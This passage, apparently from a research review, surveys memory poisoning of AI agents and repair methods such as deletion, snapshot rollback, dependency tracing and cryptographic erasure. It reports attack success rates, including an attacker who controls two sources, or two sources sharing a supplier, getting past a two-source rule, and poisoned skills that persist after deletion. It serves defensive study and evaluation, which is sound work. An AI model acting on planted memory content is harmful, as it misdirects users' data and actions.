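Labels can also be wrong because an attacker has taken over a trusted source. Louck addresses this with the two-source rule. In tests, attackers who controlled one source never succeeded. Those who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67 per cent of the time, but requiring a third source stopped them. Attacks also succeeded 67 per cent of the time when two sources shared an upstream supplier, unless the monitor had a record of the connection and counted them as one. For example, a directory and a payroll system that both copy addresses from the same personnel database should count as one source, but someone has to find the connection and record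 it in the monitor.

The user approval step is harder to secure. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire people and invite deception. In PerMIT's harmless test tasks, the gate received roughly one request per task, but models answered those requests, and nobody has measured how people would cope. Jiang and colleagues reply that the gate at least reduces every attack to a single logged decision, which a person, a model or both can check. The log would also help an investigator. The user deciding whether to send the contract learns that the address came from an email. That is a good reason to phone the colleague, but a busy user may simply approve the request.

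None of these labels records whether a statement is true. In PerMIT, trust means only that the user typed or approved something, so an address copied by hand from a forged letter is fully trusted. TMA-NM protects actions but not answers, and Louck reports that untrusted memories still slanted answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM. Louck proposes showing the source alongside the answer. PerMIT goes further and hides the text until someone approves it, which requires more approvals. Under TMA-NM, a poisoned note could lead the agent to recommend a particular supplier. If the user then typed an order to that supplier, the order would pass every check because it came from the user.

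## Removing poisoned memory and restoring the agent

None of these defences stops every attack, so developers also need a way to repair an agent after a poisoned entry has got in. Suppose the user whose assistant sent a draft contract to a false address discovers this a month later and deletes the poisoned entry. By then the assistant may have copied the address into a weekly summary, a profile of the colleague and a skill for sending drafts. Another agent may have picked it up from a shared store. Any of these copies could lead an agent to send the next contract to the same address.

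### What a deletion leaves behind

Lin and colleagues list places where traces of an entry can remain, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons from past tasks, shared stores and audit records. The abstract of SkillJack, an attack study cited by Chen, Feng and colleagues, reports that 80 per cent of attacks carried out through a skill persisted after the original poisoned records were deleted.

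Without simulating an attack, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted or corrected source records, or changed the tools the records relied on. They then measured how much of the affected material six existing memory systems would still supply to an agent. Between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent remained usable, depending on the system and the change. A high figure was predictable because none of the six can withdraw derived items, but the result is still relevant to attacks because the six include Mem0 and A-Mem, which Torres and colleagues attacked.

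Storage software also keeps copies of deleted memories. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, gave Mem0 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and then deleted every memory that matched a search for those topics. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three were still in Mem0's files, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design. This matters more for privacy than for poisoning, because a poisoned copy that the agent cannot retrieve does no harm unless someone restores it from a backup or rebuilds an index from it.

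### Four aims of a repair

Someone first has to trace the harm to its source. For example, a user who notices a misdirected contract must work back to the memory entry, then to the email it came from. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that this is possible in a fixed document collection, but a changing memory is harder to search. In one comparison, a method adapted from the auditing tool MemAudit removed only 31 per cent of the faulty memories, even with help from the benchmark's own scoring code. Signed records of how each memory was derived, like MemLineage's, would make the search easier.

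Poisoned memory can be removed by deleting the poisoned entry and everything derived from it, or by restoring the memory to an earlier state. Deletion is meant to keep later work that did not depend on the poisoned entry, whereas restoration is simpler but loses that work. Either can destroy evidence, so an investigator should copy the memory first.

Changing the agent's memory cannot undo actions it has already taken outside the system. The agent may be able to cancel a booking or request a refund, but it cannot take back a contract that the attacker has already read. A separate log of everything the agent did while the poisoned entry was in its memory helps people know whom to warn and what to reverse.

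### Removing the poison and keeping the rest

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents save malicious content, whether that content later causes harm, and whether the agents can repair their memory. It has 310 cases in 48 settings across coding, science, office work and daily life. In each case, the agent meets the content during an ordinary task and may save it. If it does, the researchers copy the poisoned memory and run two separate tests. In one, they give the agent a normal task in which the poisoned entry could cause harm. In the other, they ask it to check its memory against the authoritative files in its workspace, correct or delete only what it can confirm is unsafe, and keep the rest. The request never names the poisoned entry.

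The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of two agents, four memory systems and three models. On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases, and the attack succeeded from start to finish in 50.3 per cent. When the content stayed, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3 per cent of the time, but kept all the required genuine memories only 62.5 per cent of the time. They did both in 56.1 per cent of cases.

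Subtraction shows that the agents removed the poison but lost some genuine memories in 30.2 per cent of cases, kept both the genuine memories and the poison in 6.4 per cent, and kept the poison while losing genuine memories in 7.3 per cent. About a third of the successful removals therefore damaged the rest of the memory, which a test that measured only removal would have missed.

The table shows how often each combination achieved both. "Native" is the agent's own memory, and Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that links entries about the same people or things.

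| Agent | Memory system | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiniMax M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Native | 46.3% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw | Mem0 | 35.1% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| OpenClaw | Mem0-Graph | 38.8% | 55.7% | 86.7% |
| OpenClaw | A-Mem | 87.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| Hermes | Native | 37.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes | Mem0 | 31.8% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Hermes | Mem0-Graph | 32.2% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
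| Hermes | A-Mem | 21.2% | 48.9% | 24.0% |

A-Mem had the best repair record of the memory systems on OpenClaw with every model, but the worst on Hermes with two of the three models, so a developer cannot choose a memory system by its repair record in another agent. Small differences in the table mean little, because each case ran only once and each rate covers only the cases where that combination of agent, model and memory system saved the poison. A language model also did most of the judging, although it agreed with each of two human annotators on more than 90 per cent of 500 decisions.

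The test was easy in one respect, because the repair request came soon after the agent saved the entry, before it could affect other memories, and the workspace held correct information for comparison. A false address that had been in use for a month would be harder to remove. But a user who knew about the address could name it, which might work better than a general request for a security check.

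### Skills learned from bad skills

Harm can also pass from one skill to the next. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write skills based on its own work on 50 command-line tasks, with the skills from earlier rounds in its context. Its success rate rose from 48 per cent in the first round to 62 per cent in the third, then fell to 50 per cent in the fifth, when it had 179 skills. Removing eight skills that the researchers had identified as sources of the harm recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost since the third round. Removing those skills' descendants as well recovered 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 still lost.

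In one example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in git, a version-control program, led the agent to write two more skills. After the researchers removed the original, the agent still had the other two and failed four of seven related tasks.

These skills were bad advice that the agent had written for itself, but a skill planted by an attacker could spread in the same way. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because they depend on a small number of runs. The agent tried each task three times, so 1.7 points is two or three runs out of 150, and 6.7 points is about ten.

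Shang and colleagues conclude that the contamination is irreversible and that agents should test skills before using them. An agent that admitted only skills that had passed several checks did perform much better, reaching 72 per cent with 37 skills. But "irreversible" is too strong, because a developer who had saved the collection from the third round could have restored it.

### Returning to a snapshot

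*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with an agent's whole memory. The system saves a complete copy after every write, along with a short description of the change. To roll back, it loads the chosen copy, makes it the current version and discards the later ones. Nobody has to trace what came from the poisoned entry, because the rollback removes every later summary too. It also removes every genuine note the agent saved in the meantime, which would be a month's worth in the contract example.

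Telling a model to disregard later events is a poor substitute for rolling back its memory. Su and colleagues gave three small models the full history of a set of conversations and told them to answer as if they had gone back to an earlier point. The models answered 15 to 25 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45 to 55 per cent with ChronoMem.

Choosing the right version is hard. A user can describe the version they want, and ChronoMem searches its descriptions of past changes for a match. It picked exactly the right version 20.5 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 33.4 per cent on another (the paper's text gives 39.4). Restoring a version saved after the poisoning leaves the poison in memory, and going back further than necessary loses more genuine notes. An investigator who knows when the agent saved the poisoned entry can skip the search by giving the version number.

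After rolling back the memory, ChronoMem updates any separate search index on a best-effort basis, so a failed update could leave poisoned text in the index. To meet Lin and colleagues' rollback requirement, a system must also reapply any deletions the user has requested since the snapshot.

### Tracing what depended on the entry

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that tries to save the genuine notes. It starts from a memory that someone has already identified as faulty. The agent must have recorded which memories, tool results and claims went into each step, so that the repair software can trace which later steps the faulty memory affected. The software keeps any later item that also rests on an unaffected source, marks the other affected steps as invalid, and reruns only those needed for a corrected answer.

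They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faulty memories were poisoned, outdated, about another user, or distorted by summarising. After each successful repair, the researchers repeated the last request to see whether the error came back. The "repair held" column shows the share of all cases in which the agent answered correctly both times.

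| Method | Answer corrected | Error came back after a correction | Repair held | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace, then rerun only the necessary steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Tracing with a limited rerun corrected the most answers, but a language model's repairs were slightly more likely to last. Rerunning nearly everything was the most reliable method, but it used about four times the resources of the limited rerun.

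Errors caused by poisoned memories appear to return less often than the overall rate of 26.6 per cent. Most of the recurrences involved outdated records, where the error returned in 78.1 per cent of corrected cases. The published rates imply that it returned in only about 9 per cent of the other corrected cases. In a separate set of 50 cases with only poisoned memories, the method corrected 68 per cent, and the error returned in 5.9 per cent of those.

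However, these experiments show little about how well the software cleans up derived memories. In the 150 cases, it examined 143 derived memories, found independent support for 141 and quarantined none. Its standard for support is lenient, since one unaffected source is enough, even if it confirms only part of the memory. A note that combined the colleague's role in a project with the false address could survive because a genuine document confirmed the role.

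Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter method, MemoRepair, which immediately withdraws every descendant, then rebuilds what it can and releases only replacements that pass a check. If the agent has a complete record of what influenced what, no affected item remains usable. But much of the withdrawn material is never restored. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4 per cent of the items it considered rebuilding in one set of tool-use tasks, and 5.1 per cent in a set of long-running memory tasks. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6 and 5.5 per cent.

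### The price of thorough deletion

How much a thorough deletion destroys depends on how the agent wrote its memories. Ameur and colleagues measured this with LinEra, a system they designed for erasing private information. LinEra encrypts every memory and computes the key for a derived memory from the keys of everything that was in the model's context when the model wrote it. Destroying one source's key makes every memory derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable even in old backups, and nobody has to find those memories first. The researchers prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who later steals all the files and the current keys learns nothing about the erased contents.

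In a test of LinEra, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote memories from ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets, such as door codes. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with every file could recover 70 of the secrets or their topics. Giving each entry its own encryption key reduced this only to 67, because the summaries and extracted facts remained readable. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

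The price is that LinEra erases everything the model wrote with the source in view, whether or not the model used that source. Suppose a memory draws on *f* conversation turns (single messages) and the user asks the agent to forget a random share *p* of all turns. The memory survives only if none of its own turns is among them, which has a probability of about

(1 − *p*)ᶠ.

If *p* is 1 per cent, a memory drawing on 4 turns has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, and one drawing on 100 turns has a 37 per cent chance.

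Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of writing memories. In one, the model summarised whole sessions and was also given related memories from earlier sessions. In the other, it extracted facts from four turns at a time and was given no earlier memories. The researchers then asked questions whose evidence had survived the deletion, so any drop in answer quality was a side effect of the deletion.

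They scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Precision, *P*, is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

here multiplied by 100. For example, an eight-word answer that contains three words of a four-word reference has a precision of 3/8, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 50.

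| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average source turns behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories erased by forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories erased by forgetting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| F1 before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 after forgetting 1% and rebuilding | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |

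Forgetting one turn in a hundred halved answer quality when the agent summarised whole sessions. When it summarised four turns at a time, quality fell by about one point, little more than the uncertainty in the scores.

Designers should have each memory draw on as few sources as the task allows and, above all, keep old summaries out of the context when the agent writes new ones. The two settings differed in both respects, but an earlier run with a smaller model helps separate their effects. In that run, forgetting 1 per cent of turns erased 74.8 per cent of the memories. The researchers calculated that it would have erased only 18.9 per cent if each session's memories had drawn on that session alone.

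That run also better shows what happens when there is one bad source, as in many poisoning attacks. Forgetting a single turn erased an average of 58 of the 967 derived memories. If the sessions had been separate, it would have erased about 8.

The original conversations are also worth keeping because the agent can use them to rebuild what it lost. Rebuilding the affected session summaries took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and fully restored answer quality. If the conversations still contain a second poisoned message, the rebuilt summaries may be poisoned again.

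A four-turn window is too short to capture a pattern that emerges over months, such as a client who always pays late. The model also copied secrets word for word more often from short windows, so deleting only the original message would leave more copies behind. Guessing which sources a memory used is also unsafe. When LinEra counted only the three most similar items in the context as sources, the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets remained readable in the session summaries.

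### What no test of forgetting can establish

No current test can establish that every trace of a poisoned memory is gone, or that the agent will behave as if it had never read the attacker's text. Most systems already fail the more limited checks that exist. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests to forget on six memory systems and found that almost none passed all its checks.

A test covers only a finite number of questions, so if none of 71 secrets leaks, the true leak rate for similar secrets could still be about 4 per cent. LinEra has a proof that supports its result of zero leaks, but most systems do not. A poisoned entry may also affect only one kind of task, which the tester may never think to try.

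Testers also have to choose where to look for information that survives removal. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) studied methods for removing information from a model's weights, and found that giving the agent its memory back improved its answers about the supposedly forgotten material in five of six cases. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* covers only conversational memory, but notes that agents with tools can also leave data in caches, logs and outside services. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark, MemCut, that separates what ordinary retrieval finds from what a reader can recover when given the surviving records directly. An agent could do well on the retrieval test even though the information is still recoverable from its records.

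Showing that an agent is back to normal requires comparing it with an otherwise identical agent that was never poisoned. Researchers can create such a copy, and some benchmarks include one. A company that has used an assistant for a year usually has no clean copy with the same history.

Deletion also cannot remove what the model learned in training or what someone copied out of the system beforehand. Even LinEra's guarantee treats each source as independent of the others. If the assistant shows the user the false address and the user pastes it into a later request, that request is a new source from the user, and erasing the attacker's email will not remove the request.
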